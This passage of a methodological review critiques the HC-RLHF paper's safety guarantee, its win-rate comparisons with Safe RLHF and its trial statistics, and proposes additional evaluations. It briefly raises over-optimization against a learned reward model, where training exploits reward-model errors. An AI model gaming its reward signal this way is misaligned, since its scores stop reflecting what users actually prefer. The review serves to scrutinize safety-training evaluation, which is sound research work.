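The paper also reports much higher win rates for helpfulness, 70% with Llama and 92% with Qwen. These come from the reward model used to train both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF, and they cover only prompts where the cost model rated both answers safe.

Qwen's win rate under the outside judge was 64%, 28 points lower. The two figures cover different prompts, which could explain part of the gap, but over-optimization against the reward model would also produce a gap like this. Dai and colleagues' reward models agreed with people on only 74% to 78% of held-out pairs, so they probably made many errors that training could exploit. The 64% figure is the better estimate of what users would prefer, despite its wider margin of error.

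### The evidence for the safety guarantee

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times on a smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, with 1,000 training examples resampled for each run. They set the limit to zero and δ to 10%. None of the returned models had an average cost above the limit on a large held-out dataset.

Assuming independent trials, zero failures in 30 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. One failure would have raised the bound to about 15%. The trials weren't fully independent, because they drew on the same data and started from the same model, so the true bound is probably somewhat higher.

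Passing may also have been easy. If zero meant the same here as in the follow-up study, the starting model already had an average cost close to the limit, and training then pushed the cost well below it. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, which eases the concern that the algorithm would often return nothing. But because the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment doesn't show how well it catches unsafe ones.

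A second experiment compared the two methods at five limits, with 72,000 training examples and Llama as the starting model. HC-RLHF met every limit. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. There was only one trial at each limit, which the paper acknowledges is too few to estimate a failure rate.

The paper reports only whether the limit was met, so we can't tell how far Safe RLHF missed it. A small miss would be unsurprising, because Safe RLHF reduces the cost penalty whenever the average cost is under the limit, and the finished model can easily end up slightly over it. HC-RLHF trains against a stricter limit than the one it is tested on. Safe RLHF can do the same, because its formula includes an adjustable safety margin, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same margin. Without that, the experiment can't show whether HC-RLHF's way of setting the margin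 is better than choosing a stricter limit by hand.

The strongest part of the paper is its procedure. It keeps the safety prompts out of training and sets the pass criterion in advance. It also allows the conclusion that no model is good enough, an option few developers commit to.

### What one more table would need

A single additional table could settle most of these doubts. It would compare the SFT model, Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF with a matching safety margin, and HC-RLHF, and would report:

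- results from at least five training runs of each method, with every run listed;
- win rates on at least 200 shared prompts, with ties and intervals, from a judge that people have checked. If the true win rate for harmlessness is 58.5%, 200 prompts give about an 80% chance of detecting it;
- the share of answers that people consider harmful, alongside the average cost;
- each model's over-refusal rate;
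- how often the safety test rejects models that are known to be slightly over the limit. It should pass them no more than 10% of the time.

The last item would take the least work because it needs no new training. The researchers could take one model that misses the limit and repeat the test on many fresh samples of prompts.

The follow-up study supplies part of this, with three seeds and a separate set of harmful requests, but it compares its new models only with the SFT model and Safe RLHF, so it adds no new measurement of HC-RLHF.

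RLJ (2025), the journal of the Reinforcement Learning Conference, lists a later version of the HC-RLHF paper by the same six authors, with "Guarantees" in place of "Constraints" in the title. The journal let authors revise their papers after the conference in August 2025. The win rates and trials recomputed here are from the earlier version, so anyone relying on them should check them against the journal's tables.
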